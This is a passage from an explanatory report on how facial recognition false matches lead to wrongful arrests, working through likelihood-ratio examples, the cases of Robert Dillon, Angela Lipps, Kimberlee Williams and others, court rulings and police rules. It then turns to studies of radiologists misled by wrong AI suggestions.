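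In an ordinary investigation, police can find good fillers. Suppose they suspect a man because he had a grudge against the victim. If he is innocent, there is no particular reason he would look like the offender, beyond fitting a general description such as "white, about fifty, grey beard". Fillers who fit the same description will resemble the offender about as much as he does.

A face search removes that balance. The software picks the suspect out of millions of people because he looks like the offender, and an officer then picks fillers who look like the suspect. The fillers will usually resemble the offender less than the suspect does. A witness who chooses whichever of the six faces is closest to her memory will therefore tend to choose the suspect.

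Some geometry helps to explain why better fillers don't solve this. Treat each face as a point, with similar faces close together. Let d be the distance from the offender to the innocent suspect, and e the distance from the suspect to a filler. If the filler's differences from the suspect are unrelated to the suspect's differences from the offender, the distances combine like the sides of a right-angled triangle:

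distance from offender to filler ≈ √(d² + e²)

If the suspect's distance from the offender (d) is 3 and the filler's distance from the suspect (e) is 4, at right angles to the first, the filler is 5 away from the offender. A filler who looks more like the suspect has a smaller e but is still farther from the offender than the suspect is. This is only a rough model of how people see faces, and a filler may be closer to the offender by chance. Fillers who look very similar to the suspect also make it harder for a witness to pick out a guilty suspect.

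Such a lineup can still look fair by the usual definition, which is that nobody can tell the suspect from the fillers without remembering the offender. The suspect stands out only to someone who saw the offender, so anyone else might find nothing odd about the six photographs.

*Suspect-filler similarity* (2026) offers indirect evidence from two experiments on suspects with a distinctive facial feature. In the first, with 4,915 participants, the innocent suspect's feature fitted a description of the offender's. When the fillers had less similar versions of the feature, witnesses picked the guilty suspect more often but did not pick the innocent one more often. In the second, with 1,964 participants, the innocent suspect's feature was identical to the offender's, and less similar fillers made witnesses worse at telling innocent suspects from guilty ones. A face search tends to create the second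 situation, though these experiments varied only one feature and did not use face searches to find the suspects.

### What the witness adds to the odds

The equation for likelihood ratios extends to two pieces of evidence:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × LR₁ × LR₂

LR₁ is the likelihood ratio of the face match. LR₂ is that of the witness's choice, or how often witnesses pick a guilty suspect divided by how often they pick an innocent one. If the witness's errors are independent of the software's, investigators can work out LR₂ using how often witnesses pick innocent suspects in general. Otherwise, they need the rate for innocent people whom a face search has already selected.

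In the earlier example, a search of 10 million records left odds of 0.045 to 1 that a flagged person was the offender, a probability of about 4 percent. Suppose a witness picks a guilty suspect 60 percent of the time. The table shows how much her choice raises the odds, depending on how often she would pick the suspect if he were innocent. All the figures are illustrative.

| If innocent, the suspect is | Chance that the witness picks him anyway | LR₂ | Odds afterwards | Probability that he is the offender |
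|---|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary suspect | 6% | 10 | 0.45 to 1 | 31% |
| A lookalike | 50% | 1.2 | 0.054 to 1 | 5% |

An investigator who treats the lookalike as an ordinary suspect will think the case is about six times as strong as it is. A second witness who picks the same man makes the mistake worse. The investigator will think the probability of guilt has risen to 82 percent, but for a lookalike it is only about 6 percent.

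The 6 percent figure is realistic. *Eyewitness Lineup Identity (ELI) database* estimates that witnesses pick an innocent suspect 4.9 percent of the time in six-person lineups. It divides the rate of all mistaken choices in lineups without the offender by six, so witnesses must have picked someone in about 29 percent of those lineups. The 60 percent figure is plausible too, since *Testing a potential alternative to traditional identification procedures* puts average accuracy in six-person lineups at around 50 percent.

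The 50 percent for lookalikes is more of a guess. If a lookalike attracted all the mistaken choices in the database study, witnesses would pick him 29 percent of the time. The likelihood ratio would then be about 2, and the probability would rise to 8 percent, so the witness would still add far less than she seems to. To reach 50 percent, the lookalike would also have to attract witnesses who would otherwise have picked nobody. This could happen, because a strong resemblance may feel like recognition. The Association for Psychological Science's *Witnesses Confuse Innocent and Guilty Suspects with ‘Unfair’ Lineups* reports that witnesses are more willing to pick a suspect who stands out.

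The lineup's weakness matters less if the match was already strong. In the earlier example with excellent mugshots, about 96 percent of the people flagged were the offender before any witness saw a photograph. The danger is greatest when police have a poor picture and rely on a witness to make up for it.

### Robert Dillon's arrest

Robert Dillon, the Florida crab fisherman, was arrested after an AI system matched him to a poor-quality picture and a witness picked him out. The following account comes mainly from the amended complaint his ACLU lawyers filed in July 2026, so it gives his side of the case.

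On the night of 2 November 2023, a man in a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach repeatedly asked a girl under twelve to leave with him. The next morning, a police officer looked at the security footage and took two photographs with his phone. Dillon's lawyers believe that the officer photographed a computer screen, and that police used these pictures for the search instead of exporting frames from the video. Photographing a screen can add glare, distort colours and lose detail. The man's face was already partly in shadow and turned away from the camera.

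The lead investigator, Scott O'Connell, sent the pictures to nearby police agencies. James Walters, a sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office, replied on 15 December. O'Connell's notes record "a 93% match on facial features" to Dillon, who lived in Fort Myers, more than 300 miles away. The lawyers believe Walters did not tell O'Connell how many other candidates the search returned or how they scored. ACLU of Florida's *Complaint* (2026), the original version of the lawsuit, identifies the database as FACES, which held more than 38.5 million images in 2022. The amended version does not identify the database.

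O'Connell telephoned Dillon that afternoon. Dillon recalls saying that he had never been to Jacksonville Beach and had a scar from his hairline to his nose. He remembers O'Connell replying that he was convinced it was Dillon. Dillon's lawyers allege that O'Connell never recorded the call in the case file.

On 10 January 2024, another officer showed the restaurant's manager six photographs, first one at a time and then all together. The manager picked Dillon and wrote that she was "100%" sure. She had worked on the night of the incident. The lawyers say she did not witness the crime, but she had told O'Connell that the man's behaviour towards the girl gave her "a weird feeling", although she was busy and did not see or hear everything he said to the girl. Police never showed the girl any photographs.

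Unlike the contractor who picked Robert Williams, the manager had at least seen the offender in person. If Dillon and the offender looked different in real life, she could have caught an error caused by a shadow or a bad camera angle. She was much less likely to catch the error if they really did look alike, and more than two months had passed. Her certainty is weak evidence that she was right. Melissa Colloff, a psychologist who led an experiment with almost 9,000 participants, warns that when a suspect stands out in a lineup, witnesses could misjudge how far to trust their own decision. In her experiment, however, the suspect stood out because of a visible mark, not because a search had found a lookalike.

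The manager also told O'Connell that the man was a regular customer she had seen several times. This made her more likely to recognise him, but it also made Dillon a very unlikely suspect, because he lived 300 miles from the McDonald's. The lawyers allege that O'Connell wrote in the warrant application that the manager had picked Dillon, but left out that she had called the man a regular customer and that Dillon lived so far away.

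The day before the lineup, O'Connell had looked for independent evidence by requesting licence-plate reader records for Dillon's two vehicles. Two days after the lineup, an analyst reported that no reader in the county had recorded either vehicle from the day before the incident to the day after. The lawyers allege that O'Connell left this out of the application, along with Dillon's denial and the poor quality of the pictures.

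The application did state that the manager had picked "the same subject identified by Sergeant Walters using facial recognition technology". A judge reading this would naturally see two pieces of evidence that agreed. The judge signed the warrant on 1 August 2024, and a deputy arrested Dillon at home on 26 August. Dillon spent the night in jail, and prosecutors dropped the charges on 24 October.

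The defendants do not appear to have answered the allegations publicly. Jacksonville Beach police and the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office told Good Morning America that they could not comment. Before the lawsuit, the police had said only that the decision to go ahead with a warrant belonged to the State Attorney's Office. The Pinellas County Sheriff's Office, which runs FACES, was a defendant in the original complaint but not the amended one. It rejects the claim that it failed to train officers and blames only the officer who decided there was enough evidence for an arrest, according to WUSF's *How an AI facial recognition tool led to a Florida man's wrongful arrest* (2026).

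The Pinellas office also said it was wrong to arrest someone solely because of a face search. But O'Connell also had a witness, and he may have believed that her choice independently confirmed the match. In News4JAX's *Fort Myers man sues Jax Beach police, JSO after AI facial recognition* (2026), Ann Liebschutz, a government affairs specialist, argues that police can avoid such arrests by taking proper care over warrants. That seems right for this case if the allegations are true, since O'Connell already had the evidence that pointed away from Dillon. Care is less likely to help an officer who thinks the lineup has confirmed the match.

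*When Facial Recognition Technology (FRT) Goes Wrong* (Fitzgerald, 2026) describes a similar case, in which a witness picked Beau Burgess from a set of photographs after a false match. Dillon's lawyers count fifteen publicly known wrongful arrests after face searches in the United States. In more than half, a witness picked the wrong person from a lineup. The count doesn't show how often lineups mislead witnesses, because it leaves out lookalikes whom witnesses rejected and police never arrested. Detroit and Indiana now forbid arrests based only on a match and a lineup.

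### A second look at the same two pictures

Police can also check a match by comparing the pictures themselves. In January 2026, officers arrested Alvi Choudhury, a 26-year-old software engineer, at his home in Southampton and held him for almost ten hours. Thames Valley Police suspected him of a £3,000 burglary in Milton Keynes, about 100 miles away, after a facial recognition search of the national police database. The force denied that the arrest was unlawful and said it was based on the "investigating officers' own visual assessment" after the match, Wilding and Booth report in *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary*.

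The officers may well have compared the faces themselves and sincerely concluded that they matched. But they saw Choudhury's picture only because the software had rated it as similar to the burglar's. They also knew about the match, and the label experiments found that such knowledge can make people more likely to answer "same". The force admitted to Choudhury that the arrest may have resulted from bias in the software, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the officers' assessment was a separate safeguard.

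A second look would add little even if the second reviewer knew nothing about the first decision. Suppose that 20 of every 100 false matches are close lookalikes, and that each reviewer has a 90 percent chance of accepting each of these but only a 5 percent chance of accepting each of the other 80. The first reviewer accepts 22 of the 100, including 18 close lookalikes. The second reviewer sees only those 22 and accepts about 16. A reviewer who would catch 78 percent of false matches when working first would therefore catch only about 25 percent when working second.

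The second reviewer's effect on the odds is just as small. If reviewers accept 80 percent of true matches, the first reviewer's "same" has a likelihood ratio of 80/22, or about 3.6, which raises the probability of a true match from 4 to 14 percent. The second reviewer's "same" has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.07 and raises the probability to 15 percent. Someone who treated the two opinions as independent would multiply the odds by 3.6 twice and arrive at 37 percent.

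A second look is more useful if the first reviewer was careless or untrained, or if the second reviewer has a better picture. It may also work better when the reviewer can see the suspect in person. The officers who questioned Williams realised that he was not the man in the still, and Choudhury says the officers who came to interview him knew he was not the burglar once they had compared the footage with his picture. Police had already arrested both men by then.

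Choudhury says that the burglar looked about 18, had lighter skin, a bigger nose and no beard, and resembled him only in his curly hair. If so, the officers should have been able to reject the match. They may have missed the differences because they compared the footage with an old photograph. Choudhury's custody picture dated from 2021, when police wrongly arrested him after someone attacked him on a night out. He would have been about 21 then, much closer in age to the man he describes. The force has not said which picture its officers used, and Choudhury has an interest in stressing the differences because he is seeking damages. Doughty Street Chambers' *Automated facial recognition software* lists false imprisonment and breaches of data protection and equality law among his claims.

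### Records that can contradict a match

A face-matching program, a restaurant manager and a detective with a mugshot are all comparing faces. *Science, evidence, law, and justice* describes eyewitness identification as a form of forensic pattern comparison in which one of the patterns is a memory. Location, payment and phone records can be wrong too, but usually for other reasons, such as when someone lends out a car, leaves a phone at home or uses a stolen card. Looking like someone who paid for a meal in Jacksonville Beach does not make an innocent man more likely to have paid for one there.

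Records can therefore contradict a false match. Suppose that plate readers would have recorded at least one of Dillon's vehicles 70 percent of the time if he had been the offender, allowing for the chance that he travelled some other way. Finding neither vehicle then has a likelihood ratio of about 0.3, which reduces the probability that he was the offender from 5 percent after the lookalike lineup to less than 2 percent. Even if police had wrongly treated the lineup as independent evidence, the probability would have dropped from 31 to 12 percent.

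Payment records might have been more useful, because they could have identified the offender without anyone comparing faces. The footage apparently shows the offender at the counter collecting food that he had not ordered there, so Dillon's lawyers infer that he ordered online or through the restaurant's app. Such an order would normally leave a payment method, phone number or email address. The lawyers believe police never asked for these records, or for footage of the regular customer's earlier visits. The older footage might have been clearer, but police would still have had to compare the face in it with Dillon's.

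A payment record could also have strengthened the case against Dillon if he had been guilty. Suppose an order in his name would turn up 80 percent of the time if he was the offender, and once in 100,000 times if he was an innocent lookalike. Finding one would have a likelihood ratio of 80,000, so the original odds of 0.045 to 1 would become 3,600 to 1. These numbers are also invented, and the calculation assumes that the payment record is independent of the resemblance. That assumption can fail. A brother, for example, might both resemble the offender and share his payment card.

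Police also have to take the records seriously when they conflict with the match. The FBI did not do this when it found no record that Brandon Mayfield had travelled abroad. O'Connell obtained the plate records but, according to Dillon's lawyers, did not follow them up or tell the judge about them. Choudhury offered officers evidence that he had been in work meetings in Southampton on the day of the burglary, but they took him into custody anyway. The officers would have needed to check the meeting times and whether he had attended in person, but a colleague who was in the room with him could have confirmed where he was without comparing him with the man in the footage.

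## How "investigative lead only" rules fail in police work

American police policies have long warned that a face match is only an investigative lead, a reason to look into someone but not enough to arrest them. An arrest requires probable cause, or enough evidence to reasonably believe that the suspect committed the crime. The ACLU (2026) wrote in a letter to the police chief of Anne Arundel County, Maryland, that police had received such a warning before most of the known wrongful arrests involving face matches.

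These rules fail partly because their wording is vague. Under Anne Arundel's current policy, a match does not establish probable cause "without further investigation", and officers must "establish their own probable cause". The policy doesn't explain what would count as further investigation. A detective who compares two photographs and sees a resemblance may honestly believe he has followed the rule.

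The warning also has to reach everyone who relies on the match. Often one office runs the search, a detective in another office receives a name, and a prosecutor and a judge read the detective's summary. Each can take the previous person's approval as a sign that somebody has checked the match. If eight checks each catch half of the false matches that reach them, as in the earlier calculation for Robert Williams's case, one false match in 256 gets through. If each person relies on the others and catches only 5 percent of those false matches, about 66 percent get through.

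### Angela Lipps

In April and May 2025, a woman used a fake US Army identity card to withdraw tens of thousands of dollars in a series of bank frauds in Fargo, North Dakota. Police in West Fargo, a separate city, were investigating a similar case. They ran the photograph from a fake card through their own facial recognition software, which proposed Angela Lipps, a grandmother in Tennessee, as a possible match. Fargo's police chief, Dave Zibolski, gave this account in MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026). An earlier report, Biometric Update's *US woman jailed 5 months after facial recognition mismatch, lax police work*, said the software searched the surveillance video instead.

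West Fargo's detectives had searched the photograph on a fake card, which may not show the person who carries it, so even a correct match would have established only whose face was on the card. They knew where the picture came from, and they decided they did not have enough evidence to charge anyone in their own case. Their chief later described the result as a potential suspect "with similar features to Angela Lipps", according to Reason's *Fargo Police Refuse To Apologize To Tennessee Grandma* (2026). The detectives gave Fargo her name at its request. They could have stopped the error here by stating clearly which picture they had used and why they were not pressing charges themselves.

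Fargo's detectives wrongly assumed that West Fargo had searched the surveillance pictures as well. One of them compared the video with Lipps's driving licence photograph and social media accounts, and concluded that she was the woman in the video. This comparison added little to the match. A fraudster needs a card with a photograph that a bank clerk will accept as hers, so anyone who looks like the photograph will probably look like the fraudster too.

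The detective had better ways to check. Nathan Wessler, an ACLU lawyer, told A&E that police had the perpetrator's fingerprints and DNA, and could have checked Lipps's alibi or sought a warrant for her phone's location history. The detective could also have called West Fargo to find out which picture the software had searched.

Prosecutors, who could have asked the same questions, reviewed the case and decided that there was probable cause. How much they knew is in dispute. According to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026), Lipps's lawsuit alleges that the detective, Lucas Heck, did not disclose that the match came from the fake card or that such matches are only leads. The lawsuit also alleges that Heck knew Lipps lived in Tennessee and that she did not fit the physical description of the woman in the footage.

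US Marshals arrested Lipps at gunpoint in July 2025 while she was looking after four young children. They had a warrant and did not have to review the evidence behind it before arresting her. A Tennessee jail then held her for 108 days as a fugitive. In extradition proceedings, courts mainly check whether the prisoner is the person named in the warrant, and Lipps was that person. Fargo police say they first heard on 5 December that she was in custody, according to a news aggregator's summary, Particle.news' *Fargo Police Defend AI-Linked Probe After Woman’s Wrongful Jailing*. By then she had been in North Dakota for about five weeks.

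Her defence lawyer, Jay Greenwood, finally checked by asking for her bank records. They showed her buying cigarettes in Tennessee when the frauds took place more than 1,200 miles away. The jail released her on Christmas Eve, more than five months after her arrest. She had been unable to pay her bills and had lost her home, her car and her dog. The Federation of American Scientists describes a longer wrongful detention of this kind, although one of her lawyers called hers the longest in the country. Christopher Gatlin spent 17 months in jail after a search with a grainy photograph of a hooded, partly hidden face.

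Zibolski first defended the investigation. He did not learn until March 2026, after the criminal case had ended, that the detectives had wrongly assumed that West Fargo had searched the surveillance pictures. He then sent the pictures to the state's intelligence centre, whose analysts returned other possible suspects, according to Particle.news' *Fargo Police Tighten Facial Recognition Use After Wrongful Jailing*. He apologised for the damage to public trust, but not to Lipps, because the investigation was still open.

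Prairie Public's *Fargo PD's use of facial recognition technology is now under review* (2026) lists the department's temporary rules. Only criminal investigators may use facial recognition, and a unit commander must approve and track each search. Searches must go through state or federal agencies, not another police department's software. These rules would have kept West Fargo's result out of the case. But none of them requires evidence beyond the match before an arrest, and a state search can also return a lookalike.

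Lipps sued Fargo and Heck for $10 million in federal court on 15 September 2026 (Agraz, 2026, *Tennessee Grandmother Jailed Nearly Six Months After AI Facial Recognition Match*). The lawsuit alleges that Fargo had no policy, training or oversight for facial recognition at the time.

### Kimberlee Williams

Two police departments misunderstood each other in Lipps's case. In Kimberlee Williams's case, the paperwork left out facial recognition altogether. The following account comes from the ACLU, which represents her.

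In December 2019 and January 2020, someone impersonated bank customers at branches in three Maryland counties and withdrew thousands of dollars. Sean Adams, an investigator at SunTrust bank, obtained security camera pictures of the impostor. Somebody who responded to an alert on Crimedex, a service investigators use to share information about suspects, ran a facial recognition search and suggested Williams, who lived in Oklahoma. It is not known who ran the search, which picture they used or how many other candidates it returned.

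Over the next five weeks, the suggestion turned into a recognition:

| Date in 2020 | Document | Description of the identification |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March | Adams's memo to Montgomery County police | An alert "suggested, using facial recognition software," Williams as the suspect |
| 13 March | Adams's memo to police in Anne Arundel and Prince George's counties | "the impostor was recognized as Kimberlee Williams" |
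| 1 April | Anne Arundel police report | The same words |
| 8 April | Anne Arundel application for charges | The same words |

Adams knew that the name had come from software. He disclosed this in his first memo, but also claimed that a comparison with Williams's arrest photographs had "resulted in the identification". He didn't mention the software in his second memo, so a reader could easily have assumed that someone who knew Williams had recognised her.

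Kristine Mays, the Anne Arundel detective, received only the second memo. She could have asked Adams who had recognised Williams, and how, but she copied his sentence into her report instead. She noted Williams's previous arrests for writing bad cheques, and wrote that a side-by-side comparison of her arrest photographs with the bank's pictures led to the belief that Williams was the impostor. Like the detective in Fargo, Mays was comparing two faces that software had already selected for their similarity. Her department had no facial recognition policy at the time, but even a strict one might not have helped, because she could not have known from the memo that it applied.

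The judicial officer who reviewed the application had even less information. The application mentioned arrests "in several different jurisdictions" but named only Lawton, Oklahoma. Mays had records showing arrests in Oklahoma and Ohio and no connection with Maryland. With those records, the officer might have asked why a woman from Oklahoma would withdraw cash in the suburbs of Washington.

On 20 April, Brandon Mengedoht, a Montgomery County detective, wrote in an email copied to Mays that he was unsure how the bank had identified Williams and would need "a separate verification". Mays had already applied for the charges, but nobody arrested Williams for another 14 months, which left plenty of time to reconsider. The ACLU found no sign that Mays inquired further. Montgomery County also charged Williams, despite its own detective's doubts.

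On 23 June 2021, Williams went with her daughter to deliver food to a military base in Lawton. Guards checked her identity card, found a Maryland warrant and detained her. They had no reason to know how the case had begun. She spent about three weeks in an Oklahoma jail before a Maryland officer collected her. Montgomery County dropped its charges in October but transferred her to Prince George's County, which held her for another two months. By the time the last two counties dropped their charges in December, she had spent about six months in jail.

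Her Facebook posts showed her in Oklahoma for part of the period when the frauds took place. Bank and phone records could have confirmed where she was. A cheque used in one of the frauds was made out to a name unconnected with the victims' accounts, and the ACLU found no record that anyone had looked into it.

The three counties with cases against Williams all got the name from the same bank investigator, who got it from a single search. Their charges therefore seemed to corroborate each other but were not independent evidence against Williams.

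### Arrests without other evidence

The broadest evidence on how police treat matches comes from a January 2025 Washington Post investigation, whose figures appear in Biometric Update's *Problem with police use of facial recognition isn’t with the biometrics*. The reporters identified 75 departments that use facial recognition, and 40 shared records of cases in which it had led to arrests. Of those, 17 had records that lacked enough detail to show whether officers had tried to corroborate the matches. Of the other 23 departments, 15 had arrested people without independent evidence connecting them to the crime.

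That is 65 percent of the departments with usable records, not of their arrests, since a department with one such arrest counts the same as one with fifty. The departments that shared records may differ from those that did not, and some of the people arrested without other evidence will have been guilty. Still, the figures show that officers in many places, including 12 states, disregarded the standard warning.

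Many users also had no training in what a match means. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in September 2023 that seven federal law enforcement agencies had begun using facial recognition services without requiring staff training. The agencies ran about 60,000 searches before they required it. At the FBI, only 10 of 196 people who had used one of the services had completed the training.

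Training might not have made these people better at rejecting lookalikes, since the short courses researchers have tested barely improved face comparison. But it's much easier to teach someone to write down which picture they searched and to pass on the warning with the name. In both Fargo and Maryland, that information could have prompted someone to look for other evidence.

### What the courts have decided

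Judges could enforce the rule by excluding evidence or letting people sue when police treat a lead as an identification. So far, their rulings have depended heavily on what other evidence police had and what police told the judge who signed the warrant.

Street cameras in Cleveland recorded a man shooting Blake Story in February 2024. Six days later, detectives saw a man with the same build, hairstyle, clothing and walk on a live camera near where the gunman had fled. They sent pictures of him taken at a shop to a fusion centre, which shares intelligence between police agencies. The centre ran them through Clearview AI, which searches billions of photographs from the internet, and named Qeyeon Tolbert. Its report carried a warning to treat results as investigative leads and verify them independently.

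In applying for a search warrant, the detective wrote only that police had "received an identification" from the centre, and mentioned neither the software nor the warning. A judge signed the warrant, and police found a gun and a dark Adidas tracksuit in Tolbert's flat. In January 2025 the trial judge threw out this evidence, comparing the fusion centre to an anonymous informant. Prosecutors said they probably could not convict Tolbert without it, according to The Record's *Prosecutors say they can't obtain murder conviction after judge throws out evidence*. Cleveland police told The Record that the fusion centre, not the police, had decided to use facial recognition.

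An appeal court reversed the ruling that September, but it did not approve the warrant. In *State v. Tolbert*, Calabrese (2025) wrote for the court that the trial judge had skipped necessary findings. The trial judge first had to decide whether the detective had knowingly or recklessly misled the issuing judge. If so, he had to remove the false statements and decide whether the rest of the application still established probable cause. He also had to decide whether the detective had presented an important inference as fact, which would have kept the issuing judge from testing it.

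By April 2026 the state was appealing again. The *Amicus Curiae Brief of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), which supports Tolbert, argues that suppressing the evidence was right and that the search had returned photographs of several people. The state has a stronger argument here than it would in a case like Lipps's, because the detectives had followed the man by his clothes, walk and movements before they had a name. But the match linked Tolbert only to the man in the shop, and the link between that man and the gunman depended on the detectives' own observations.

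Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking in February 2023, when she was eight months pregnant, and held her for about ten hours. A facial recognition search of petrol station video had produced her name, and the victim then picked her photograph from a lineup. Woodruff sued. Insurance Journal's *Judge Dismisses Lawsuit Against Detroit Officer in Facial Recognition Arrest* reports that Judge Judith Levy called the arrest troubling but dismissed the case in August 2025. Woodruff's lawyer had not shown that the officer lacked probable cause, and the officer had not immediately known of anything that ruled her out as an accomplice. The lawyer said he planned to appeal.

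Levy recognised in the same ruling that a witness is likely to pick a false match from such a lineup. Apparently, an officer can rely on a witness's choice even though a court understands why it may be wrong.

Alain Vizcay Osorio's lawsuit has fared better so far. Police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested him for cheque fraud in 2024, and prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank. In November 2026 Judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss his suit against the detective, Ryan Kilmer, ruling that the constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026).

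Meredith also refused at this stage to grant Kilmer qualified immunity, which protects officials from lawsuits unless they violated a right that was already clearly established. Meredith saw "good reason" to think that nobody would have issued the warrant if Kilmer had fully explained how he arrived at Osorio's name. Kilmer denies wrongdoing, and the ruling only lets the case go forward.

The two lawsuits do not settle what counts as corroboration. Woodruff's case had a witness, while Osorio alleges that his had only the match. Lipps's case falls between them, because a detective compared the pictures but no witness picked her out. If courts accept an officer's own comparison as corroboration, police can satisfy the *Osorio* ruling by comparing the same two pictures again.

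### Detroit and Indiana

In 2024, Detroit settled Robert Williams's lawsuit for $300,000 and agreed to new police policies that address this problem. Officers may no longer seek an arrest warrant based only on a face match and a lineup. Before officers hold a lineup, a supervisor must make sure that reliable evidence independent of the match connects the suspect with the crime.

Indiana's law applies at the earlier stage. Police who used facial recognition to identify a suspect may not conduct a lineup unless they have other evidence that the suspect committed the crime. This protects the witness's memory as well as the suspect, since a witness who has picked the wrong face once may remember that face later.

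Rules about lineups would not have helped Lipps or Kimberlee Williams, because no witness picked either of them from a lineup. The ACLU therefore wants Anne Arundel to apply Detroit's restrictions to every human identification, including an officer's own comparison of the pictures. It also wants the county to ban reliance on searches by outside organisations. Alonzo Sawyer's case is another reason to cover more than lineups. In 2022, Maryland transit police asked his probation officer to confirm a match, and he did. The probation officer retracted the identification only after Sawyer had been arrested.

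The main objection to such rules is that they will sometimes delay the arrest of a guilty person. A victim may be the only source besides the video, and under Indiana's law police could not show her the suspect's photograph until they found other evidence. How often this happens is unknown.

There is also no good evidence yet that either rule has reduced wrongful arrests. Detroit's three known cases all predate its settlement, but three cases over roughly four years are too few to reveal a trend. At that rate, two and a half years would pass without a case about 15 percent of the time by chance. Cases also take time to emerge. Kimberlee Williams's arrest became widely known almost five years after it happened. A better test would check how often Detroit supervisors refuse a lineup for lack of other evidence, and what later investigation reveals about those suspects.

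### Software or users

Many police officials and people in the industry blame these arrests on how police use the software. In its article on the Post's investigation, Biometric Update argues that "it is not the biometric software that usually gets it wrong, but the police". On this view, the software does its job when it finds people who look like the suspect. The vendors warn that some matches will be wrong, and officers who ignore the warning are responsible for the result.

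The argument is strong. In Fargo, the software may have found a good likeness of the photograph on the card, but no improvement in its accuracy could have shown detectives who was carrying the card. A routine check of Lipps's bank records would have prevented her arrest. Osorio could also prove that he had not been at the bank. Police who corroborate their leads can use the software effectively. The Federation of American Scientists reports that it led to 2,878 arrests in New York in five years and helped police in New Delhi identify almost 3,000 missing children.

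But a false match is still the software's error, and better software would return fewer. Katie Kinsey of New York University's Policing Project told the Post that no one had independently tested the software under the conditions in which police typically use it, with poor pictures and officers choosing from a list. Without such tests, nobody can tell how much of the problem comes from the software and how much from the officers.

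Blaming users also does not explain how to prevent the mistake. If officers in many departments ignore the same disclaimer, a stronger disclaimer is unlikely to be enough. The Federation agrees that misuse can matter more than technical error, but it warns that people may be unable to correct the software's errors. It calls for detailed rules on when and how police may use a match. The software could also make it harder for a detective to mistake a suggestion for an identification by naming the searched picture and listing the other candidates in its report.

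### How many people

Published counts of wrongful arrests in the United States range from eight to fifteen. The Post knew of eight in January 2025, and the Federation counted at least nine as of March 2026. In April, Yu and Wessler's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests* listed Kimberlee Williams as the fourteenth. By July, Robert Dillon's lawyers had counted fifteen.

New arrests can't explain most of these differences. Police arrested Williams in 2021, before several of the cases already on the lists. The totals depend on when cases become public and which ones the compilers have found and accepted. The Federation's "at least nine" doesn't contradict the ACLU's higher figure. Fifteen is the most complete of these counts, but it is also a minimum.

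The true number could be much higher, because many defendants never learn that software picked them out. In October 2024 the Post reported on records from 15 states, covering more than 1,000 investigations that had used facial recognition, and found that authorities routinely failed to tell the people they charged about the software. Neither the application for Kimberlee Williams's arrest nor the one for the search of Tolbert's flat mentioned it. Someone who accepts a plea bargain, or whose charges prosecutors drop, may never find out why police suspected them.

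The fifteen cases also can't show how often a match leads to a wrongful arrest. If only 1 percent of New York's 2,878 arrests had been wrongful, that would be about 29 people, almost twice the known total for the whole country. If the known cases were the only ones, the rate would be far below 1 percent. Police do not systematically record how many searches they run, how many of the names turn out to be wrong and what happens to those people, so the true rate cannot be determined.

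## Doctors who follow wrong advice from software

Police records show what officers did after a false match, but not what they would have concluded without it. Medical researchers can test how wrong advice from software affects doctors' diagnoses. They take cases with known diagnoses, choose which ones the software will get wrong, and compare doctors' answers with and without its advice.

### Measuring the harm

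In the full design, doctors judge the same cases with correct advice, with wrong advice and with none. If A is the share of cases they get right in each condition:

benefit of correct advice = A(correct) − A(none)

harm of wrong advice = A(none) − A(wrong)

Some experiments compare doctors' accuracy with correct and wrong advice but don't test them without advice. The difference in accuracy is the benefit of correct advice plus the harm of wrong advice. If doctors get 70 percent of cases right alone, 85 percent with correct advice and 65 percent with wrong advice, the difference is 20 percentage points, but the wrong advice lowered their accuracy by only 5. *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (2024) reports that clinicians did much worse with incorrect AI predictions than with correct ones, but about as well with incorrect predictions as with no AI.

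Software also tends to make its real mistakes on difficult cases, which doctors might get wrong by themselves. Researchers can deal with this by planting errors on ordinary cases or by having doctors read the same cases without the software. But researchers usually plant far more errors than a good product would make, because otherwise they would need a huge number of cases.

### Mammograms with wrong ratings

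In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a rating supposedly made by an AI system. The first ten AI ratings were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The table gives the percentage of mammograms that radiologists rated correctly.

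| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7 | 19.8 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3 | 24.8 |
| Very experienced | 82.3 | 45.5 |

Experience helped, but even very experienced radiologists misrated more than half of the mammograms that came with wrong suggestions. Radiologists may have rejected wrong suggestions somewhat more often than these figures show, because someone who rejected the suggested rating could still choose another wrong one.

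The radiologists also rejected correct suggestions about one time in five. Over the 40 mammograms, these percentages work out to about 15 wrong ratings for an inexperienced radiologist, 14 for a moderately experienced one and 11 or 12 for a very experienced one. Someone who copied every suggestion would have given 12 wrong ratings. Neighbouring BI-RADS categories can be hard to tell apart, so some of these errors may be small.

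Every radiologist saw a suggestion with every mammogram, so the experiment can't separate the harm of wrong advice from the benefit of correct advice. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) adds that an error rate of 12 in 40 is far higher than that of systems in clinical use, and that the ratings had no consequences for patients. Sánchez takes the experiment as evidence that radiologists are susceptible to wrong advice, but not as an estimate of how often it misleads them at work.

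A smaller experiment did include unaided readings. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked at 20 scans of the brain's arteries twice, once with an AI's findings and once without. Some of the AI's findings were false alarms, such as a harmless widening where an artery branches. Inexperienced readers called the scans with false alarms unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. The false alarms clearly misled the beginners, but with so few readers, the result for the most experienced may not hold for experts in general.

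### Cancers that the software missed

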